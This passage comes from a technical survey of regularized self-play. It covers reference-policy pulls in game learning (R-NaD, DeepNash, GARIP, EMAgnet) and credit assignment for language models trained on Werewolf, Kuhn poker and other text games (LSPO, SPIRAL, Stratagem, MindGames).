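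A curve that stalls above zero is harder to interpret. The policy may have settled at an equilibrium that the pull has shifted, or it may have stopped changing before reaching any equilibrium. Repeating the run with a weaker pull can help distinguish these cases, because a shift caused by the pull should shrink.

In large games, nobody can calculate the best possible return against a policy, so researchers train an opponent against the frozen policy and report how much that opponent wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A policy can look safe because the opponent had too little training to find its weakness.

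### The bias of a fixed reference

The uniform reference worked so well above because uniform play is already the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use a version in which every win or loss involving paper counts double. Its equilibrium is rock 40%, paper 20% and scissors 40%. With a fixed uniform reference, learning settles somewhere else:

| Pull τ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
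|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true equilibrium) | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.401 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.386 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.439 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.267 | 0.427 | 0.228 |

The pull toward the reference policy makes paper, the rarest action, more common, which makes scissors more profitable. The probability of scissors therefore moves further from one third, even though the reference is uniform. When the reference is uniform, this kind of shifted equilibrium is called a quantal response equilibrium.

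Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) prove in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* that the KL distances between the players' policies and their references add up to at most ε/τ, where ε is the exploitability of the reference. If the reference is already an equilibrium, ε = 0 and the players' policies do not shift away from it.

A tiny τ throughout training would make the bias negligible, but learning would be slow. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with the best step size for each τ, the distance from equilibrium halves every 47 steps for τ = 0.1 and every 4,600 steps for τ = 0.01. One solution is to start with a strong pull and weaken it during training, and the other is to move the reference policy.

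R-NaD periodically resets the reference policy. It trains until the policy settles, makes that policy the new reference, and repeats. In the game with doubled payoffs and τ = 0.1, exploitability is 0.017 after the first round, 0.004 after the second and 0.0007 after the third. The pull toward the reference stays just as strong, but its bias shrinks because each reference is closer to equilibrium than the last.

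Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, starting from reference policies that play heads 99.9% of the time. With τ = 0.2, after the first round, one player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeating the calculation gives 47% and 39% after the second round, then 48% and 50% after the third.

### DeepNash and Stratego

In 2022, R-NaD became known as the learning method behind DeepNash, DeepMind's agent for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece's strength stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. There are about 10^66 possible starting arrangements for each player, compared with about 1,000 pairs of starting cards in poker.

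DeepNash learned entirely from self-play, without human games or look-ahead search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, which put it third in both of the site's rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against.

These results show strong play but don't measure how close DeepNash came to equilibrium, because Perolat and colleagues considered that estimating best responses in Stratego would take too much computation. The trained network also gave every action at least a small probability, so over hundreds of moves it would occasionally blunder. To remove these mistakes, they used further training and filters during play to set the smallest probabilities to zero.

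DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego program. Kubicek and colleagues describe a later one, Ataraxos, as superhuman. Like DeepNash, it learned through self-play with a pull toward a reference policy, and its designers weakened that pull during training.

### Plain PPO with a strong uniform pull

A pull towards uniform play is almost the same as an entropy bonus, a standard part of PPO that rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions. PPO also limits the size of each update, as magnetic mirror descent does. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had earlier performed poorly because its entropy bonus was too small.

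The earlier results of Sokota and colleagues fit this explanation. They ran PPO with default settings on two of the same games, and it did not reliably become harder to exploit during training, while magnetic mirror descent did. Rudolph and colleagues started PPO with the stronger entropy bonus from that work, tried 50 settings for each of seven methods, and retested the best five with new random seeds. PPO did about as well as magnetic mirror descent.

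R-NaD matched or came close to these methods in a few cases but usually did worse. So in games of this size, resetting the reference had no visible benefit over a well-tuned pull toward the uniform policy. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games were similar, that they stopped each run after 10 million steps, and that better settings for R-NaD may lie outside the range they tried.

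### Periodic resets and moving averages

The reference policy can also gradually follow the current policy. Without any pull towards a reference, the current policy circles the equilibrium while the average of past policies approaches it, as in the earlier section on rock-paper-scissors. That average lies near the centre of the circle, so pulling the current policy towards the average roughly pulls it towards the equilibrium.

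Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, compares this kind of reference with fixed and periodically reset ones. Savcı's figures for the latest policy in two small games, converted to exploitability as defined above, are:

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors | Random game, 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| GARIP (running average) | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| R-NaD (periodic resets) | 0.0006 | 0.047 |
| Magnetic mirror descent (fixed, uniform) | 0.0000 | 0.060 |
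| Self-play without a pull | 1.000 | 1.261 |

The fixed reference is perfect in rock-paper-scissors but biased in the random game, which matches the calculations above. GARIP's lead over R-NaD is less informative, because Savcı used default settings and the two tied after tuning. GARIP also uses the optimistic forecast described earlier, which can make the latest policy converge even without a reference.

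A moving reference can fail by falling too far behind. It then pulls the policy towards outdated play more strongly than the game's rewards pull it towards better play. Savcı measured this in the Coin Game, a two-player grid game, by training a new opponent against each finished policy. A run counted as a collapse if that opponent earned a positive return. Each percentage covers 40 runs:

| Longest lag, in updates | Moving average | Periodic resets |
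|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 50% | 47% |
| 800 | 75% | 55% |

A moving-average reference and a periodically reset one are about equally safe when their longest lags are equal, for lags of up to 400 updates. Savcı argues for the moving average because its lag stays constant, whereas the lag of a reference reset every 200 updates averages 100 but reaches 200. Choosing settings by average lag would therefore lead to more collapses with resets. Resetting every 100 updates removes the difference, so the argument supports the moving average only as a more convenient default.

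The pull toward the reference policy can be too strong. In some larger matrix games, GARIP's policy and its running average converged to each other before either reached equilibrium, and exploitability stalled at around 0.05. Games with more actions needed a weaker pull to avoid this. Optimistic learning without a reference solved the same games almost exactly.

Savcı also tested four board games with PPO. The table gives the win rate of a newly trained opponent, so lower is better:

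| Game | Moving average | Periodic resets | Fixed reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

In Connect Four and Othello, moving references helped a lot. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, ordinary self-play steadily became harder to exploit, and its final policy also beat both moving-reference agents head to head. Self-play apparently wasn't cycling through strategies in this game, so the pull toward a reference policy only hindered learning. None of the agents learned to play Hex well enough for the comparison to mean much.

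Ota and colleagues found that some pull does help in Animal Shogi. Without the entropy bonus, their method's win rate against a fixed opponent rose to 75% and then fell as the policy became almost deterministic. Their bonus was small and their training method was different, so both results can be true. A weak pull may keep an agent from committing too early, even though a strong one makes it play worse.

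### Which equilibrium the reference selects

When a game has many equilibria, the reference influences where learning ends. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had two identical rock actions. Any policy that plays paper a third of the time, scissors a third, and the two rocks a third between them would be an equilibrium. Both rocks always earn the same reward, so only the pull towards the reference changes the ratio of their probabilities, moving it towards the reference's ratio. A uniform reference leads to an even split, and a reference that plays one rock three times as often as the other leads to a three-to-one split.

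*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) conjectures that, in general, learning selects the equilibrium closest to the starting reference policy in KL distance. For a uniform reference, this is the equilibrium with the most evenly spread choices.

Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested whether one can use this rule to choose an equilibrium. In three-card Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with the lowest card at any rate from zero to one third and still play an equilibrium strategy. When Leal started the policy at a bluffing rate of 5% and set the reference at 30%, the policy ended at 30%. Swapping the two rates gave 5%. Across five small games, the result differed from the requested equilibrium by an average of 0.007 in probability.

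All these equilibria earn the same in the worst case, so the choice among them makes no difference against a perfect opponent, but it does matter against weak ones. For example, bluffing more earns more against someone who folds too often.

The method was less reliable near the edge of one game's range of equilibria, where a request for 0.32 produced 0.19. In another game, steps that were too large led different runs to different equilibria. All of them had exploitability close to zero, so an exploitability curve would not have revealed the problem. Leal's games were small enough to calculate every reward exactly, so the experiments don't show how precise this steering would be with sampled rewards or large networks.

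### A pull on every basic action

The pull toward the reference policy acts on basic actions, which causes difficulty when a strategy takes many of them. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, where each player must walk to a square marked rock, paper or scissors. The square is four steps away and the player has four moves, so one wasted move means forfeiting, which is worse than losing. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) introduced games of this type.

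With five possible moves at each step, a player moving at random reaches one of the squares less than 3% of the time, but a uniform reference pulls the player towards moving at random. Following one fixed route gives up 4 × ln 5 ≈ 6.4 units of entropy, while choosing evenly among three such routes regains only ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The pull therefore penalises walking accurately about six times as much as it rewards mixing the three strategies.

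Maidment and colleagues saw this conflict in training. While the pull toward the uniform policy was strong, agents kept forfeiting. Once it was weak enough for them to walk accurately, it was too weak to keep them mixing between choices, and they settled near a single one. Their method, EMAgnet, uses PPO with a moving average of the network's weights as the reference. The reference improves at walking as the agent does, so the pull stops opposing accurate play.

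| Game | Uniform pull, faded linearly | Uniform pull, faded by a power law | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| The same, with an added forfeit action | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| The same, with walking | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |

The figures are exploitabilities, averaged over 24 runs. The differences in the first row are within the margin of error, but EMAgnet has an advantage once the game contains actions that are always bad. Even then, its exploitability stayed well above zero, and in the walking game its policy kept circling near the equilibrium. EMAgnet also did better in walking versions of two card games. Maidment and colleagues gave each method the same tuning budget, so the comparison is fairer than one between default settings.

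A moving reference makes it easier to keep a skill while changing strategy, but it does not assign credit to either the skill or the strategy. In Running With Scissors, a loss to paper would still count equally against choosing rock and against collecting it. The pull toward the reference adds a term that depends only on how the agent's probability for each action compares with the reference's, so the term would be the same whether the agent lost because it chose rock or because it collected rock badly.

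In the walking game, Maidment and colleagues separated the two kinds of mistake after training by calculating how often each policy reached rock, paper or scissors and how often it forfeited. Frequent forfeits showed poor execution, and a lopsided mix of the other three outcomes showed a poor choice of strategy. The agents learned only from the result of the game.

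## Language models trained on Werewolf and two-player games

In a game played through talk, a language model's single action can be a whole speech, and the result may come many speeches later. A player that lies about its identity and loses may have chosen the wrong lie or told the right one badly, which is the same ambiguity as in Running With Scissors. Most of the models here play against each other, unlike the cooperative teams of language models in the firefighting section.

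The simplest training methods give every token (a word or part of a word) in an episode the same credit, which becomes coarse in long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A wrong tool call near the start of a failed task would get the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

### Turning statements into strategies

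*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to play seven-player Werewolf. Two players are Werewolves and know each other. The village consists of a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers, and each of these five knows only their own role. Each night the Werewolves choose someone to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day every survivor speaks once, then they vote to eliminate someone. The village wins by eliminating both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

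Each player on the winning side earns 300 points, and each player on the losing side loses 300. Players also earn smaller rewards for surviving a round or, on the village side, voting for a Werewolf (20 points). Most of a player's reward therefore depends on what the six other players say and do.

Methods that estimate a value for each action need a list of actions, and nobody can list every possible speech. An untrained language model can at least produce speeches, but it has habits that opponents can exploit. Xu and colleagues point out that language models favour some actions even in rock-paper-scissors. Their method, latent space policy optimisation (LSPO), repeats three stages:

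1. The model plays 1,000 games against itself. Each time a player speaks, the model writes three strategically different statements and uses one at random. A second model turns every statement into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups similar statements into clusters. Each cluster counts as one strategy.
2. The researchers replace speeches with cluster numbers, which leaves a much smaller game. Night actions and votes stay as they were. A game-solving algorithm then learns how often each role should use each cluster.
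3. Fine-tuning makes the language model more likely to produce statements from the clusters that did well. The new model then plays another 1,000 games, which may contain strategies the old one never used.

In the first iteration, Werewolves had three clusters and every other role had two. Each later iteration added one cluster per role.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The algorithm in the second stage is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and co-workers introduced in 2007 and which later became a standard method for poker. It keeps a running total, called regret, for each action in each situation. After round t of learning, the total for action a is

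R_t(a) = R_{t−1}(a) + u(a) − u(σ_t),

where u(a) is what the player would expect to earn by taking a while everyone else kept to their current policies, and u(σ_t) is what the player's own current policy σ_t earns. The amount added each round is an advantage, and the baseline is the policy's average result, as in COMA. The next policy plays each action in proportion to its regret, with negative totals counting as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

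Suppose a Werewolf can pretend to be a Villager, pretend to be the Seer, or admit to being a Werewolf. Measure u by the chance of winning, and suppose that in the third round the village has learned to distrust players who claim to be the Seer:

| Round | Chance of winning (Villager, Seer, admit) | Policy | Total regret afterwards | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 80%, 30% | 33%, 33%, 33% | +0.10, +0.20, −0.30 | 33%, 67%, 0% |
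| 2 | 70%, 80%, 30% | 33%, 67%, 0% | +0.03, +0.23, −0.77 | 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% |
| 3 | 70%, 50%, 30% | 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% | +0.21, +0.21, −0.99 | 50%, 50%, 0% |

The policy still claims to be the Seer half the time, even though this is now the worse of the two lies, because the total still includes that lie's earlier success.

CFR is called "counterfactual" because it weights each situation by the probability that the other players and chance would bring it about, ignoring the player's own probability of steering towards it. A player can therefore keep learning about a situation that it currently avoids. Whereas REINFORCE learns only from the action the player took, CFR values every available action from the same point. FLARE does something similar when it replays a fire without one agent's action.

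Werewolf is too large to search completely, even with clusters. Xu and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the regrets, searched a few moves ahead from points in simulated games, then let the current policies play to the end. They describe the policies as near-optimal, but CFR's usual guarantee covers the average policy in a two-player zero-sum game, while Werewolf has seven players, most of whom do not know who their teammates are. The researchers measured win rates but did not test how much an opponent trained to beat these policies could win.

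### From a strategy back to a sentence

The third stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled better than the other. DPO makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model moves from the original. The original model has the same role as the reference policy in the last section.

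LSPO forms its pairs from the three statements that the model wrote at each turn and ranks them by the regrets of their clusters. The paper calls the statement with lower regret the preferred one, but in its own formula, higher regret marks a strategy that did better than average. This may be a slip or an unstated change of sign, because training in the stated direction would teach the model the strategies that CFR avoids.

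In LSPO, CFR learns what to attempt from cluster numbers alone, so it can learn that a Werewolf should claim to be the Seer without any information about how such a claim sounds. DPO then trains the language model to put that choice into words. OPRE also separated choosing a strategy from carrying it out, but its options learned from the results of games. LSPO assigns the same regret to every statement in a cluster, so its training data cannot favour the more convincing ones. The model's skill at lying persuasively must therefore come mostly from its original training, and any improvement is a side effect.

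Clustering also hides differences that affect which strategy is best. If half the statements in a cluster win 80% of games and the other half win 40%, CFR evaluates the cluster as a single strategy that wins 60%. It then favors another cluster that wins 65% and misses the best statements. K-means groups statements by similarity of meaning, whereas OPRE's categories formed around differences in expected return. K-means may therefore group two accusations that differ only in the name of the accused, even though one may expose a Werewolf and the other may condemn the Doctor. With only two to five clusters per role, the categories can hold little information about whom a player accused.

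Adding clusters helps to some extent. In the first iteration, one of the Werewolves' three clusters contained players accidentally giving themselves away. That cluster later disappeared, and new ones contained invented Seer reports and defences of the other Werewolf. The Seer at first either kept quiet or revealed its role, and by the third iteration it also asked the village to vote together against a suspect.

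### How much LSPO improved

Xu and colleagues tested each version and each of four other agents against the final LSPO agent in 100 games per side. ReAct and ReCon only prompt a language model to reason before it speaks. The Cicero-like agent learns to choose among 13 strategies that people wrote in advance. SLA learns to choose among statements from a fixed language model.

| Agent | Wins as Werewolves | Wins as the village |
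|---|---|---|
| LSPO, iteration 1 | 54% | 18% |
| LSPO, iteration 2 | 63% | 23% |
| LSPO, iteration 3 | 73% | 27% |
| ReAct | 58% | 16% |
| ReCon | 60% | 16% |
| Cicero-like | 66% | 21% |
| SLA | 69% | 25% |

LSPO improved on both sides with each iteration, and the village went from identifying Werewolves 59% of the time to 72%. But after one iteration, LSPO was no better overall than ReAct, and after two it was about level with the Cicero-like agent. Its final lead over SLA was four percentage points as Werewolves and two as the village, but with 100 games, the standard error of such a difference is about six points.

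The final LSPO agent also had the advantage of facing a copy of itself, an opponent much like those it had trained with. None of the tests used held-out opponents. The 73% and 27% in its row are the two sides' win rates in the same match-up, which is why they add up to 100%. Werewolves therefore win about 73% of games between equally skilled players.

The one ablation tested an agent without fine-tuning, which used CFR's policy to pick a cluster and then prompted the original language model with examples from that cluster. It won 63% of games as Werewolves and 25% as the village, compared with 70% and 30% for LSPO after one iteration. LSPO won more often in both roles, but the differences are smaller than the reported margins of error of 8 to 12 points. The experiment also did not test whether using clusters and CFR is better than training the language model directly on wins and losses.

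### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model directly on wins and losses. The model plays noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple trading negotiation, all as two-player zero-sum games in text. One network plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is playing. On each turn it writes its reasoning and then a move. The only reward is +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game, and REINFORCE applies it to everything the player wrote during the game.

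One seat may have an advantage over the other. If the first mover wins 60% of games and there are no draws, the first seat averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 per game and the second averages −0.2. A single running average over both seats would be useless as a baseline because each game adds one win and one loss, which keeps the average at zero.

SPIRAL's role-conditioned advantage estimation keeps a separate running average b for each game and seat. After a game with reward R, it sets

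new b = 0.95 × b + 0.05 × R, and advantage = R − new b.

Updating b before subtracting it only multiplies the advantage by 0.95. Once the averages have settled, and leaving out that factor, the example gives:

| Seat | Average reward | Advantage of a win | Advantage of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Second | −0.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 |

With this adjustment, a win from the weaker seat counts for more than a win from the stronger one, and each seat's advantages average zero. Without it, training would on average make everything written in the first, stronger seat more likely and everything written in the second less likely. These effects cancel over many games but add noise to any one batch.

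Differences between the seats add little noise in this example. Subtracting the exact averages lowers the variance of the signal by 0.2², or 4%. The running average mostly reflects the last few dozen games and is itself noisy, so the reduction is only about 1.5%. The method is more useful when the seats are very unequal. If the first mover won 90% of games, subtracting the exact averages would remove 64% of the variance.

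### Training without the seat averages

Removing the seat averages had a much larger effect than this example suggests. Within the first 100 to 200 training steps, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it began answering with only its move. Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. With the averages in place, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and general reasoning scores rose from 40% to 47%.

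Liu and colleagues blame the variance of the updates, and their measurements fit that explanation. Without the averages, the size of the updates fluctuated and then dropped almost to zero. Variance from the seats alone could do this only if the games were far more lopsided than 60 to 40, at least early in training. The ablation shows that the averages kept this training run stable, but it doesn't establish how.

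Playing games also improved the models' scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which they had practised. The table compares SPIRAL with training the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The scores are averages over the eight tests:

| Model | Before training | Imitating winning games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
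| Qwen3 8B Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker 8B Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already received that training and gained 2 points or less. Part of the large gains may therefore come from learning to work through a problem and give an answer in the required form, which many kinds of training could teach. The game results are consistent with this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 4B base model won 19% of games across six types and SPIRAL raised this to 60%, but the instruction-following version of the model already won 58%.

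Self-play did better on the reasoning tests than training against a fixed opponent. The model trained against one version of Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning 51% to 52% of its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this steady win rate as a sign that self-play remained challenging. However, the model could also have been cycling through strategies without improving overall, since learners in rock-paper-scissors also beat their recent selves. SPIRAL's improvement against Gemini 2.0 Flash, including in three games it had not trained on, is better evidence that it was not merely cycling.

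### The seat is not the opponent

The seat average is the same for every opponent and style of play. Suppose the first mover's 60% win rate averages 80% against cautious play and 40% against aggressive play, and the two styles are equally common. Its average rewards are +0.6 and −0.2, so subtracting the seat average of +0.2 leaves average advantages of +0.4 and −0.4. Training therefore reinforces whatever the agent wrote against a cautious opponent and discourages whatever it wrote against an aggressive one. The opponent's style accounts for 16% of the variance in reward, four times as much as the seat.

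A separate average for each style of opponent would remove that part, but not the interaction between the two players' choices. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen and calls a bet wins if the opponent is bluffing with the jack and loses if the opponent has the king. The player has the same information and takes the same action both times. The seat average subtracts the same number from both results, so the call earns credit in one game and blame in the other. In rock-paper-scissors, both seat averages would settle near zero, so SPIRAL's adjustment would not stop the circling.

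In Werewolf, by contrast, average rewards would differ widely between roles. If the Werewolves win 73% of games between equal players, their average reward is +0.46 on SPIRAL's scale and the village's is −0.46. Subtracting these averages would lower the variance of the rewards by 21%, but it still would not show which villager's speech lost the game.

### Stratagem: grading the reasoning

A win also doesn't show whether the player reasoned well. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, build on SPIRAL by having GPT-4 grade what the player wrote. They change the advantage to

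new advantage = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ,

where A is SPIRAL's advantage. The first grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is. Listing the cases and calculating an expected value scores high, while a rule of thumb such as "King beats Queen" scores low. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays consistent over the game.

For the first mover in the example above, who wins 60% of the time, the formula gives:

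| Reasoning | φ | ψ | After a win | After a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, develops during the game | 1 | +1 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| General, does not develop | 1 | 0 | +0.8 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Specific to the game, does not develop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific to the game, gets worse | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Multiplying by φ removes both credit and blame from game-specific reasoning, so after a loss a rule of thumb gets no penalty while general reasoning gets the full one. If the two kinds of reasoning win equally often, φ gives general reasoning no net encouragement. General reasoning has to win more often to benefit. The bonus for ψ does not depend on the result, so it can reward a player who reasoned well but lost to a lucky opponent. It can also reward reasoning that GPT-4 rates highly but that doesn't help the player win.

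In a blind comparison, five people rated how abstract the models' reasoning was, as opposed to specific to the game. They gave SPIRAL 3.2 out of 5, Stratagem without ψ 3.8 and the full version 4.1. For how well the reasoning developed, the scores were 3.1, 3.4 and 4.2. On mathematics tests, Stratagem beat the researchers' own run of SPIRAL, but that run scored well below the original:

| Model, all based on Qwen3 4B Base | MATH500 | AIME24 | AMC23 |
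|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, original results | 78.2 | 19.7 | 61.6 |
| SPIRAL, run by Feng and colleagues | 71.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| Stratagem without ψ | 74.6 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
| Stratagem | 76.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |

Stratagem only roughly matches SPIRAL's original results, but the two groups used different hardware and test procedures. The rerun of SPIRAL is a fairer comparison, and Stratagem clearly beats it on these tests. But AIME24 has only 30 questions, so a rise from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers. The original SPIRAL scores on AIME24 and AMC23 are averages over 32 attempts at each question, while the newer scores appear to come from single attempts. Feng and colleagues tested removing ψ but did not test removing φ alone.

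### Full credit in won games, reduced credit in lost ones

SPIRAL and Stratagem assign one advantage to a whole game. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure (2025)* distinguishes three ways to reward multi-turn tasks: a reward only for the final result, a single reward at the end that sums the intermediate and final rewards, and a separate reward at each turn. The last two can add up to the same total, but only separate rewards show how much each turn earned.

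The In2AI team built such rewards for MindGames, a 2025 competition between language-model agents. The organisers' report, *MINDGAMES (2026)*, describes how In2AI trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a repeated three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Colonel Blotto, and Codenames, in which one member of each team gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words on the board it refers to.

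After each game, In2AI's program works backwards through the turns to assign credit. Linked actions, such as a clue and the guesses that follow it, share credit or blame. Every action in a won game gets full credit, whatever its immediate result, while the same action in a lost game gets reduced credit. The program leaves out turns that had no result to learn from, such as a valid clue followed by a guess that the game could not read. If a rule violation ends a game early, the program identifies who was responsible.

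The rule protects moves that look bad by themselves but belong to a winning plan, such as conceding one area in Colonel Blotto to win two others. It also avoids treating everything in a lost game as a mistake. To see what this adds, suppose that every clue in a won game earns 1, and that in a lost game a good clue earns 0.5 and a bad one earns 0:

| Clue | Opposing team | Chance of winning | Average credit |
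|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Weak | 80% | 0.90 |
| Bad | Weak | 70% | 0.70 |
| Good | Strong | 30% | 0.65 |
| Bad | Strong | 20% | 0.20 |

A good clue raises the chance of winning by only 10 percentage points, but it raises the average credit by 0.20 against a weak team and 0.45 against a strong one, so the difference between good and bad clues is easier to learn. The gain comes from judging clues separately in lost games. If every action earned 1 after a win and 0.5 after a loss, subtracting the average and rescaling would turn the credit back into an ordinary win-or-loss reward.

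The table also shows that the rule wrongly rewards a bad clue against a weak team more than a good clue against a strong one, because the opponents largely decide who wins. In2AI compares each turn with other turns from the same type of game, which does not correct for the opponent. Over many games, the opponent's effect is noise, as it was with SPIRAL's seat averages.

Judging clues by their immediate results can also cause an error that more games would not fix. Suppose an ambitious clue looks good at first but leads to a win only half the time, while a modest clue looks poor but leads to a win 60% of the time. Under the numbers above, the ambitious clue earns an average reward of 0.75 and the modest one 0.60, so training favours the clue that wins less often.

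Instead of using self-play, In2AI trained its model against one large model prompted to be aggressive, cooperative or unpredictable, and later also against the strongest commercial models of the time. These opponents did not learn during training, so the model did not have to keep adjusting to changes in their policies, and their variety made it harder to succeed by exploiting one habit. Other teams ran into both problems. One team's agents learned to counter particular Colonel Blotto opponents and drifted towards always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another team gave up on self-play in the competition's version of Werewolf because its policy got worse as its opponents changed.

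In2AI's model finished first among small models across the three games and first in the open division, ahead of entries built on GPT-5. The report attributes these results to the system as a whole, including how it chose opponents and handled errors, and gives no result for the same system without the credit rule.

The rankings are also more reliable in Colonel Blotto than in Codenames. In the final stage of Codenames, 34 of In2AI's 69 games included an illegal clue by another player, which ends the game at once, and only 4 included one by In2AI. Many of those results reflect the other players' mistakes more than In2AI's clues. In Colonel Blotto, 97 of In2AI's 98 games were free of errors, and it had the highest rating among the small models, 36.8 to the runner-up's 31.8.
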